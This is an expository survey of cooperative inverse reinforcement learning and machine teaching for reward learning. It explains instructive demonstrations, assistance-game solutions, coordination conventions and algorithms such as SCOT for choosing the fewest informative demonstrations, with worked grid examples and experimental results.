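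This demonstration works even though seeing one of each leads the IRL robot to conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, which rules out the true value of 0.49. Two staples would have left 0.49 possible, and she would choose them under the showing formula of Ho and colleagues, which favors demonstrations that raise belief in the true reward function. In the CIRL game she cares about what the robot will do, so she makes one of each, because the robot then makes the right supplies despite its error about θ.

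### What the theorem covers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some apprenticeship games the person's best response to an IRL robot is not the expert demonstration. They don't show how common such games are. A small change to the example would make the expert demonstration her best response. If the robot could make only 45 of each instead of 50, starting with one of each would lead to a total reward of 46, and the larger of 92(1 − θ) and 92θ is never less than that.

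A demonstration is therefore worth a sacrifice only if it improves the robot's later behavior by more than the person loses in giving it. In that case, she has an incentive to break the assumption behind the robot's learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations meant to help the robot learn quickly.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

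In the office example, they could compare every possible move. For larger tasks they needed an approximation, and they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with θ as the list of weights. A common kind of IRL robot then tries to reproduce the feature totals that it saw in the demonstration. An instructive demonstrator chooses the trajectory τ that maximizes

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

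Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along her trajectory, and φ_θ is the list the robot would expect, on average, from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward she earns. The second is a penalty for the distance between the two lists, and η sets how much reward she will give up to reduce that distance. The robot's expectation is an average over many possible trajectories, some of which visit less rewarding parts of the map, while an expert's single trajectory may visit only the best part.

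Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, starting from the middle. The robot then started at a random location and acted alone. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features, each centered on a location that both players knew. The researchers drew 500 random sets of feature weights and tried an expert and an instructive demonstration on each. In the case they illustrate, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, and the robot learned the location of that reward but little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

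Instructive demonstrations led to better results on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by planning with its inferred weights, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviors those two rewards imply (p < 0.0001 for each). On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because a reward with fewer features is easier to teach.

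The first measure counts only what the robot loses afterward, not what the demonstrator gave up while teaching. So the simulation is good evidence that instructive demonstrations teach this robot more, but not that the extra learning makes up for the demonstrator's loss. The demonstrator also knew which learning algorithm the robot used.

A second simulation varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be. The robot lost the least reward when it expected a moderate amount of error. If it expected random behavior, it could learn nothing from her actions. If it expected perfection, many different weights predicted the same trajectory, so she couldn't show the robot which of them were right.

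### From two players to one planner

Games in which two players have different information are extremely hard to solve in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the CIRL game by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players can see, and so doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The person then takes the action listed for her θ. In the office example, the rule is to make two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, and one of each otherwise.

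The coordinator is a single planner that can't observe part of the state, so it faces a standard problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner keeps a belief about whatever it can't observe. The number of states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. Because the problem is a POMDP, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ, not the whole history of the game.

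The difficulty is that the coordinator has many rules to choose from at every step. If the person has three possible actions and there are six possible values of θ, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through them. For any plan the robot might follow, the planner can calculate what each of the person's actions would be worth to her under each θ, and keep only the action she would choose.

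They tested this on a cooking game in which each recipe is one value of θ. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Researchers have since studied far larger games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had around ten or fewer.

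### What the solutions assume about the person

The original reduction assumes a person who always chooses the best action. Malik and colleagues relax this assumption by letting her make mistakes, provided that the probability of each action is a known function of its value to her, as in a Boltzmann policy. That value already takes the robot's future responses into account, so she teaches imperfectly but still knows how the robot will respond.

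Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, make the same assumption explicit. The person in their model follows a Boltzmann policy and can infer the robot's current belief from its behavior. The robot is a pragmatic observer. Because each player's policy depends on the other's, they look for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other, which they call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They borrow this idea from Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching, but their person wants a good result for the team and teaches only as far as teaching helps achieve it.

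In one of their examples, the person wants soup, but the robot wrongly believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup and helps her make it. A literal robot never infers this from the same actions.

They also simulated a game with four recipes, in which the robot started with no preference among them. The table gives the share of games that ended with the right dish. Their parameter β is converted to a temperature.

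| Person's temperature | Person only doing, literal robot | Person teaching, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 (always the best action) | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the person makes many mistakes, because her actions are then weak evidence of the reward. But at a temperature of 0.2, teaching more than doubles the success rate.

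These results come from simulated people who follow the model. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 real people cooked with two virtual robots. They told each participant that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching. Each human-robot pair had two turns to complete a recipe. Across all games, the student robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08), and its advantage was clear only in the hardest version, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot.

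Many participants said that they behaved much the same way with both robots. One described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If people teach even a robot that isn't designed to expect it, designing a robot to expect teaching gives it an advantage. But the sample was tiny, ten of the participants had a technical background, and a two-turn game is easy to think through, so the pilot can't establish that people would anticipate a robot's beliefs over a long task.

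How much the person has to know depends on the game. In the office example, she needs to know only how the robot will reply to each of her three moves. The robot would give the same replies even if it expected her to make one of each whenever θ was between 1/3 and 2/3, so she doesn't need to know what it assumes about her behavior. In a larger task, different assumptions would lead to different replies, and a lesson designed for one robot could mislead another.

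### Agreeing on a code

As with the white and orange tiles, a game can allow several codes, each an equilibrium. Even two players who understand each other's reasoning can fail if they follow different codes. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or red button to ask for a blue or red object. Even using the blue button to ask for the red object works if both players follow that code.

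The office game also has a backward equilibrium, in which the person makes two paperclips when she wants staples and the robot responds by making 90 staples. If θ is 0, so that paperclips are worthless to her, she earns 90 in total instead of 92. She can't gain by switching to staples on her own, because the robot would then make 90 paperclips and she would earn only 2. The natural code, in which she makes the item she wants, is slightly better for both players, but a mismatch between their codes loses almost all of the reward.

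Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, and they say that nobody can program a person to follow her half. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the related objection that, in an efficient solution, the person might send θ to the robot, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. Fisac and colleagues rule this out by assuming that she can't or won't tell the robot her recipe. But the rules still allow her to send a code through her actions if both players know it, and then a demonstration need not resemble the task.

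People often settle on a convention without discussing it because one option, which economists call a focal point, stands out. A machine has to share the person's sense of what stands out to find the same focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that game theory alone doesn't predict which of several equilibria will occur. Guaranteeing a unique focal point takes strong assumptions, such as that players judge salience the same way and break ties by the same convention.

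*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses ordinary doing as the focal point, which is also where the models of showing start. The person chooses her best response to a literal robot, and the robot chooses its best response to that person.

In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone building A alone would have to place the next block at the side, but someone building B could start with either. A block at the side is therefore twice as probable if the goal is A than if it is B. If the robot's initial belief in A is b, a literal robot that sees a block at the side raises that belief to 2b/(1 + b).

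When b is below 1/3, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot completes B by placing its block at the side. Either way, someone who wants A can't get it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational builder of B might also start at the side.

A person who anticipates the robot's reply will start B with a block on top rather than at the side, because the robot will then almost certainly complete the shape correctly. If she started at the side, the robot would be more likely to mistake her goal for A. Since she starts B with the top block, a block at the side can indicate A, and a pragmatic robot that follows this reasoning can identify either goal from one block.

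Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning leads to an optimal equilibrium if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. The blocks meet both conditions because the order of placement doesn't affect the finished shape, but in the office game signaling can reduce the reward. When θ is 0.49 and the robot already knows it, the person can make two staples and the robot will still make 50 of each item, for a total of 51.02. When she has to signal her goal, she gets 51 because the signal reduces the reward by 0.02.

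The robot's certainty also depends on the person almost never making mistakes. Suppose b is 0.2 and she assumes the literal robot has a temperature of 1. After she chooses a block at the side, the pragmatic robot's belief in A is 0.95 if her own temperature is 0.1, but only 0.31 if it is 1, which is too low for the robot to build the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in calculations, so it is unknown whether real people would choose the top block for this reason.

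### How long the lesson has to pay off

Players who don't share a convention might develop one through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds of a CIRL game (also called an assistance game) without agreeing on anything beforehand. The person changes her policy only rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

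They compare the total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Over T rounds, their players' shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree on a code in advance, it grows as T^(1/2). Cutting the guaranteed shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without a code and 100 times as many with one.

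This assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can tell when it has misunderstood. Learning by demonstration is harder in this respect, because the robot in the original game sees only the person's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, the usual situation when someone demonstrates a task.

The LessWrong post *general cooperative inverse rl convergence* proves that a person and a robot will come close to an equilibrium if the person can teach. The post calls this assumption "somewhat cheating" because it packs several steps into one. The future must also matter enough for the person to give information, the robot to change its behavior and both to adopt better policies.

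The office game can illustrate how the reward a person gives up by teaching affects her decision to teach. Suppose she makes 200 items on her turn instead of 2, while the robot's options stay the same. If both make only staples, the total reward is now 290(1 − θ). If both make only the other item, it is 290θ, and if both split evenly, it is 150. She therefore splits her production only when θ is between about 0.483 and 0.517, a range less than a third as wide as before. If θ is 0.46, she makes 200 staples and the robot follows with 90 more. She would have preferred 50 of each from the robot, which would have been worth 1.4 points more, but to signal this she would have had to split her own production and lose 8 points.

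## Machine teaching: the fewest demonstrations that convey a reward function

In the office game, the person decides for herself how much a lesson is worth. Machine teaching fixes the outcome in advance and looks for the cheapest training data that will produce it. The teacher knows what the learner should end up with and how it learns, so she can work backward from the target to the data. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem for a learner that uses IRL:

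minimize TeachingCost(D), subject to Loss(w*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D)

D is the set of demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights w*, and the learner infers weights ŵ. The loss is the reward under w* that the learner gives up by planning with ŵ. The cost is the number of demonstrations or of state-action pairs in them, but it could also count dangerous demonstrations more heavily. The constraint limits the lost reward rather than the error in the weights because many different weights explain the same behavior.

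*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses the reverse form, which minimizes the learner's error subject to a limit on the teacher's effort. It also states an assumption that both forms need, which is that the teacher can't just give the learner the correct parameters. This is a little odd when the teacher has to know them to compute the lesson. It makes more sense when the learner is a person, or when the aim is to measure how hard a task is to teach.

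### The teaching dimension

The question of how few examples are enough is older than IRL. The computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, whose *On the Complexity of Teaching* appeared in 1995, answered it for concepts with a measure called the teaching dimension. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, define it as follows. For each concept in a class, find the smallest set of labeled examples that rules out all the other concepts. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets:

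TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |S| : c is the only concept in C that fits S }

In Shafto and colleagues' three-cell line game, each labeled cell is one example. Two labels can identify the full line or a single cell, but identifying a two-cell stretch takes all three, so the teaching dimension is 3.

The learner in this definition doesn't know anyone is teaching him, so he resembles the literal observer. Walsh and Goschin also describe the "subset teaching dimension", which assumes that teacher and learner each expect the other to act optimally. As in the later rounds of the line game, this learner takes an ambiguous pair of labels to mean a two-cell stretch, so two labels are enough for every stretch. The reduction can be much larger in other cases. If at most one of n cells belongs to the concept, a literal learner needs n labels to find out that none does, while a learner who reasons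 about the teacher needs one.

### What a single action rules out

A demonstration contains a series of decisions, and each one limits the possible weights. If an expert takes action a in state s, then a must be worth at least as much as any alternative b. Let μ(s, a) be the list of discounted feature totals she can expect if she takes a and then acts optimally. Her choice implies

w · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0

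The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

A grid with two rows and three columns illustrates this. The task ends at the top left. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white. Entering a white cell earns w0, entering the grey cell earns w1, and there is no discounting. From the top right, the demonstrator can go straight through the grey cell and into the final white one, which earns w1 + w0. She can also detour along the bottom row, entering four white cells and earning 4w0. If she takes the detour, then 4w0 ≥ w1 + w0, so w1 ≤ 3w0.

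Now suppose she starts at the bottom middle and goes left, reaching the end through two white cells. If she had gone right first and then turned back, she would have entered four. Her choice implies that 2w0 ≥ 4w0, so w0 ≤ 0 and white cells carry no bonus. She could also have gone up through the grey cell, and because she didn't, w1 ≤ w0. The learner still can't tell whether grey is bad enough to justify the long detour.

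The demonstration from the top right also passes through the bottom middle, so it supplies all of these constraints. Together they reduce to w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 3w0. If a white cell has a reward of −1, the grey cell's reward is at most −3. Brown and Niekum analyze the same grid with a discount factor of 0.9 and get w1 ≤ 2.539w0. The single demonstration from the top right conveys everything that optimal behavior in this grid can reveal about the reward function. If the starting cell were drawn at random from the five available, it would take five demonstrations on average to get the one from the top right.

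A half-space learner assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, so one careless step onto grey, which implies w1 ≥ 3w0, may permanently rule out the true weights. Brown and Niekum prove that Bayesian IRL behaves the same way when it treats demonstrations as error-free, which corresponds to a temperature near zero. At a higher temperature, that step would only weaken the learner's belief in the true weights.

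### Shrinking the set of possible weights

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, measure a learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of weights still possible. They estimate this volume by drawing random weight vectors from a box and finding the share that satisfies every constraint so far. In the six-cell grid, with both weights between −1 and 1, the constraint w0 ≤ 0 leaves 50 percent of the box. Adding w1 ≤ w0 leaves 12.5 percent, and the demonstration from the top right leaves about 4.2 percent.

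Finding the best set of demonstrations would mean comparing every combination, so Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm is greedy. At each step it adds the demonstration that most shrinks the volume of possible reward functions. If the teacher chooses randomly between equally good actions, the algorithm first picks the starting state that is best on average. It then samples several trajectories from that state and keeps the most informative one.

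The algorithm was tested on two small maps with three features. On the first, the agent has to reach a star in one corner over light or dark ground. When both kinds of ground carry the same penalty, the algorithm starts its single demonstration at the farthest point from which both ways around are equally long. When dark ground carries a higher penalty, it starts where the length of one route balances the penalty of the other. On the second map, the agent can finish at a star or a diamond. If these are equally valuable, the best starting points lie around the midpoint between them. One demonstration isn't enough on this map, because someone who walks to the star might only be avoiding the diamond.

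Cakmak and Lopes conclude that a good teacher demonstrates decisions between real alternatives. If every plausible reward function leads to the same route from a starting state, a demonstration from that state gives the learner no information about which one is correct. They later turned this advice into instructions for human teachers.

They also compared the chosen demonstrations with optimal demonstrations from random starting states, measuring how often an IRL learner's actions matched the correct policy. To reach similar performance with random starts, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations in the two tasks on the first map and about 8 times as many in the two tasks on the second. The demonstrator was equally skilled in both conditions, so the difference comes entirely from the starting states. These ratios depend on the maps. Random starts do badly where decision points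 are rare, and would do better on a map where most cells involve an informative choice.

### Why a small volume can mislead

Brown and Niekum identify several problems with using volume to measure uncertainty. The most serious one arises when two actions are equally good. Suppose that w1 = 3w0 in the six-cell grid, so the two routes from the top right tie. Demonstrating the detour implies w1 ≤ 3w0, and demonstrating the direct route implies w1 ≥ 3w0. Together they leave only the weights with w1 = 3w0, which form a line with no area. If the learner also had to learn the weight for orange cells elsewhere on the map, the remaining weights would form a flat sheet in three dimensions, which has no volume. The weight for orange could still be anything, but no random sample would land on the sheet, so the algorithm would calculate that no uncertainty remained and stop.

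The stopping threshold is a second difficulty. The full lesson in the six-cell grid leaves 4.2 percent of the box, and no further optimal demonstration can reduce this, so the algorithm would run forever with a threshold of 1 percent. With a threshold of 15 percent, it would accept the demonstration from the bottom middle as sufficient. A learner taught that way might conclude that a grey cell takes away only twice as many points as a white one. If white really takes away 1 point and grey takes away 5, the learner would take the direct route from the top right and lose 6 points, when it would lose only 4 on the detour.

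The volume is also hard to estimate when there are many features. If one weight vector in a million remains possible, a sample of 100,000 vectors will probably contain none that are still possible.

### Covering the constraints instead

Brown and Niekum replace the volume with an exact target, the behavioral equivalence class of the teacher's policy:

BEC(π) = { w : π is optimal for the reward w · φ(s) }

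Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s. Ng and Russell had already shown that this class is the overlap of the half-spaces from every optimal action in every state. Demonstrations supply some of these half-spaces, and the teacher can stop once they supply enough to define the whole class.

Brown and Niekum state that any weights in this class lead to zero loss, as long as they don't give every state the same reward. This can fail, but only for weights on the boundary of the class, where extra policies become optimal. In the six-cell grid, for example, the weights w0 = 0 and w1 = −1 belong to the class but give white cells a reward of zero, so a learner with these weights has no reason to finish the task and could wander among the white cells forever. A learner that samples its weights at random will almost never pick boundary weights.

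Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy and the expected feature totals for each action in each state.
2. List the half-spaces that define the behavioral equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from each possible starting state.
5. Repeatedly choose the candidate that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered, until none are left.

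A constraint is redundant if the others already imply it. In the six-cell grid, w1 ≤ w0 is redundant because w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 3w0 imply it. To test a constraint, SCOT leaves it out and uses linear programming to check whether any weights that satisfy the rest would violate it. If none would, it deletes the constraint. The remaining problem is set cover, the standard computer science problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

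The half-spaces can also be seen as the separate points of a lesson. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) calls them "knowledge components". For a robot vacuum cleaner, one component might be how much farther it will travel to keep its distance from the furniture.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. The table gives the averages.

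| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| Random pairs from the optimal policy | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stops too early. Even with 10 million samples and nearly three hours of computing, it chose about half as many pairs as SCOT, and the learner took the wrong action in almost a fifth of the states. Removing redundant constraints cut SCOT's lesson to about a quarter of its length without affecting the loss. Ties explain only part of the volume method's failure. When Brown and Niekum used a teacher that always resolved ties the same way, the method still chose too few demonstrations with ten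 or more features.

With about as many pairs as SCOT, random selection led to a loss of only 0.015. This is far better than the volume method's result, which suggests that the volume method did badly mainly because it stopped early. SCOT's clearest advantage over random selection is a lower share of wrong actions, but most of the mistakes it prevents would have reduced the learner's reward only slightly. The benefit is much smaller than Cakmak and Lopes found, probably because features scattered at random over a grid create decision points almost everywhere.

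### What the greedy method guarantees

Brown and Niekum claim that SCOT is a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" to the minimum number of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This can't be literally true, because no method can use fewer demonstrations than the minimum. They might mean that SCOT uses at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the minimum, but greedy set cover has no such guarantee.

The standard argument explains where the number comes from. Suppose there are n constraints and the best possible set of k demonstrations covers all of them. At any stage, those k demonstrations would cover everything still missing, so at least one of them would cover 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After t choices, the number of constraints left is therefore at most

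n(1 − 1/k)^t ≤ n·e^(−t/k)

Suppose at least k demonstrations are needed to cover all n constraints. After the greedy method makes k choices, at most n/e constraints remain, so it has covered at least 63 percent of them. To cover them all, it may need about k ln n choices, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 20 constraints and a minimum of 5 demonstrations, this bound is about 15.

The greedy method can choose more demonstrations than necessary. Suppose there are 30 constraints in two groups of 15. One demonstration covers the first group, another covers the second, and a third covers eight constraints from each. The greedy method starts with the third because it covers 16 constraints, more than either of the others. If further demonstrations cover four, two and one of the remaining constraints from each group, it picks those as well. It then uses four demonstrations when two would have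 been enough, which is more than 1.58 times the minimum. Brown and Niekum's proof does not rule out this pattern, though the demonstrations available in a real grid might never form it.

Cakmak and Lopes claim a similar guarantee for volume, which is correct after a change of sign. They define their measure as the negative of the remaining volume, so their inequality implies that the greedy method leaves less volume than the best possible set of demonstrations, which is impossible. The standard theorem applies to the volume removed by a fixed number of demonstrations. If the best set of that size leaves 4.2 percent of the box, the greedy set might leave as much as 39 percent. In either form, the guarantee is too weak to explain the good results in the simulations.

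### A yardstick for learners that ask questions

An active learner chooses the states in which it wants the expert to give demonstrations, but it has to guess which demonstrations will be informative. A teacher who knows the reward function can work this out, so Brown and Niekum used SCOT to estimate the best an active learner could do.

The experiment compared four active learners on 100 random 10-by-10 grids. Each time a learner chose a state, it received an optimal 20-step trajectory starting there. The first learner chose states at random, and the second chose the state where it was least sure which action to take. The third chose the state whose demonstration it expected to change its beliefs about the reward function the most. The fourth chose the state where its best guess had the largest 95th-percentile loss across the reward functions it still considered possible.

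All four performed about equally well at first. After more questions, the learner that asked where it was least sure of the action did no better than random, while the last two did better. The learner that asked about the largest potential loss came close to SCOT's performance.

Brown and Niekum describe the use of SCOT here as a way to find a lower bound on the number of questions a learner needs, but the result isn't strictly a lower bound because the greedy method may use more demonstrations than necessary. SCOT also picks the demonstration that covers the most constraints, which isn't always the one that reduces the loss the most. An active learner could therefore beat it, at least for a while. SCOT is still a useful benchmark, because a learner that does much worse has room to improve.

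### Efficient demonstrations only

Every demonstration that SCOT or Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm can choose follows the optimal policy. The teacher decides where to start and which action to take when several are equally good. She never loops, repeats a crossing to make a point or gives up reward to teach, as demonstrators in Ho and colleagues' models sometimes do. She could still cross a safe orange tile in the four-cell grid, since both routes there are optimal. All the benefits in these simulations come from selecting among optimal demonstrations.

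The restriction follows from how the learner interprets actions. Suppose every demonstration in the six-cell grid has to start at the bottom middle. A demonstrator who wants to show how bad grey is might walk to the top right, turn away from the grey cell and come back around the long way. A person watching might well understand, but a half-space learner would treat her first step to the right as optimal and conclude that w0 ≥ 0. When she later went left from the same cell, it would conclude that w0 ≤ 0. Only weights that give white cells neither reward nor penalty would remain, so if white cells actually carry a penalty, the learner would have ruled out the true weights.

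Walsh and Goschin study teachers who depart from the optimal policy. In their billiards example, a good player sets up each shot to make the next one easy, so someone watching her play will rarely see a difficult shot. To teach the game, she has to create situations she would normally avoid.

Their learner learns how the environment works, not what the teacher is rewarded for. It doesn't assume her actions are optimal, so an inefficient action can't mislead it about her preferences. In one example, the environment is a row of bits. The teacher can flip the first bit or shift the whole row by one place, and each bit has its own unknown probability of shifting successfully. If the only reward is for turning every bit to 1, an optimal performer never turns a 1 back into a 0. Once a bit is 1, shifting it reveals nothing more. At a success probability of one half, each bit provides only two useful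 observations per attempt on average. A teacher who arranges the bits as alternating zeros and ones makes every shift informative for every bit.

In another example, the teacher drives a taxi around a 5-by-5 grid to demonstrate the conditions under which each action works. She deliberately tries actions that will fail, and visits corners that aren't on the way to any passenger, because she can test several conditions there at once. Teaching all the conditions took 63 steps when the learner made no assumptions about the teacher, and 45 when it could draw conclusions from what she left out.

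Leaving something out can be informative even when the results are random. Suppose a coin is biased toward tails and the learner only has to find out which way it is biased. The first flip comes up heads. If the coin were biased toward heads, the teacher would stop there. When she flips again, the learner can conclude that the coin favors tails, whatever the second flip shows.

This freedom makes planning harder. Walsh and Goschin prove that finding the shortest lesson is at least as hard as the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. If the reward at each city is unknown, the teacher has to visit them all, so the shortest lesson is the shortest tour. Their practical algorithm greedily picks a set of informative examples, then visits them by always going to the closest one remaining.

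### Teachers who follow the learner's progress

SCOT plans the entire lesson before it starts. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher observe the learner's current policy before choosing each demonstration, as a driving instructor does when she notices that a student can't park. Their learner adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration:

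new weights = old weights + η × (feature totals in the demonstration − feature totals the learner expected)

The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. If the demonstrator drives on grass less than the learner would have, the weight for grass goes down.

The "omniscient" teacher studied by Kamalaruban and colleagues knows the learner's update rule and current weights. At each step, it picks the demonstration from the optimal policy that will bring those weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to reduce the loss to ε grows only as log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in loss takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. The proof assumes that the teacher knows the learner's weights, that the learner can represent a nearly correct reward function, and that at every step some available demonstration moves the weights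 in almost exactly the right direction. The last condition is demanding because the teacher can only use trajectories that the optimal policy actually produces.

The "blackbox" teacher doesn't know how the learner updates its weights. Every so often, the teacher tests the learner from each starting state, then demonstrates the task on which the learner's total reward differs most from the teacher's.

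The experiments tested both teachers in a driving simulator with eight types of road. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones but not grass, pedestrians or a carpool lane. Both teachers taught it faster than one that chose demonstrations at random. The blackbox teacher spent most of its demonstrations on roads with the new features, although it was not told which skills the learner lacked. On the road with the carpool lane, the learner did even better with the blackbox teacher than with the omniscient one, because the blackbox teacher concentrates on the tasks with the largest difference in reward.

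That strategy fails when the learner can't improve. In another version, using the reserved lane earned a bonus, or a penalty if police were present. A learner that could only add up weighted features couldn't represent this exception. The blackbox teacher kept returning to the task with the largest gap, but the learner made no progress and performed worse overall than it did with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a more flexible reward function.

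Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, propose a rule that requires neither the learner's update rule nor the true reward function. It uses only the two policies. The difficulty of a demonstration for an agent is 1 divided by the probability that the agent would take all the same actions. The teacher chooses the demonstration with the highest ratio of difficulty for the learner to difficulty for herself:

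score = Π π_teacher(a | s) / π_learner(a | s)

The product runs over the steps of the demonstration. Suppose the teacher would take every action in two three-step demonstrations with probability 1, while the learner would take each action with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The scores are 1.4 and 37, so the teacher chooses the second. She favors demonstrations made up of actions that she is likely to take but the learner is unlikely to take.

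Yengera and colleagues prove that this rule brings one common type of IRL learner steadily closer to the target, under certain technical conditions. They derive the same ranking for learners that copy actions without inferring a reward function. A learner without a teacher can also use the ranking to order demonstrations, if it is given a measure of each task's difficulty.

### Learners who see different features

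All the teachers so far assume that the learner can observe every feature that affects the reward. But a human driver teaching a car notices things that the car's sensors don't register. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show that an optimal demonstration can be risky when the learner can't observe some of the features that affect the reward.

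Their example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent has to move left or right at every step. The best policy is to go to the right end and move back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step on average. But the learner can only tell whether it is in the center cell, so a demonstration of this policy teaches it only to stay away from the center. Moving back and forth between the two leftmost cells does that equally well but earns an average of −0.75 per step.

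The teacher could instead move back and forth between the center and the cell to its right, earning 0.25 per step. If the learner still got the direction wrong, it would move between the center and the cell to its left and earn −0.25 per step. Haug and colleagues conclude that the less rewarding demonstration is better in the worst case. But if the learner is equally likely to go either way, both demonstrations lead to an average reward of zero.

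The teaching risk measures the danger. It is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner can't see, after the whole vector is scaled to length 1. If the learner observes only some of the features, this is the square root of the sum of the squares of the hidden weights. In the row of cells, the learner sees only the center, whose weight is zero, so the teaching risk is 1, the maximum. If the teacher makes the right end visible, the risk drops to 0.77, and if she also makes the left end visible, it drops to 0.45. When the learner matches the features it can see, the difference between its true reward and the teacher's is at most the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between their full feature totals.

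Demonstrations can't lower the teaching risk, so Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features as well. This might mean installing a sensor in a car or pointing out something for a person to watch for. Their algorithm adds the feature that lowers the risk the most, demonstrates the task, and repeats. In 100 random grids, it did much better than adding features at random and almost as well as a method that simulated the learner's response to every available feature. That method took far longer and required knowing how the learner worked.

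### More than one environment

Even a learner that sees every feature can't learn more from one environment than optimal behavior there reveals. In the six-cell grid, no number of optimal demonstrations can show whether the penalty for a grey cell is 4 or 10 times that for a white one, because both justify the detour. Suppose a second grid offers the same shortcut but a detour of eight white cells. If the demonstrator takes the shortcut there, then w1 + w0 ≥ 8w0, so w1 ≥ 7w0. Together, the two grids imply that the grey penalty is between 3 and 7 times the white one.

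*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to make use of this. The extended version first chooses environments whose constraints complement each other, then the feedback to give in each. With the same amount of feedback, learners taught this way lost substantially less reward in new environments than learners whose feedback was spread uniformly.

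Besides giving demonstrations, the teacher can say which of two trajectories is better, correct a trajectory, or stop the learner partway through. If she makes no mistakes, each piece of this other feedback adds one half-space, while a demonstration adds several because it compares each action with all the alternatives. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did when feedback was unlimited.

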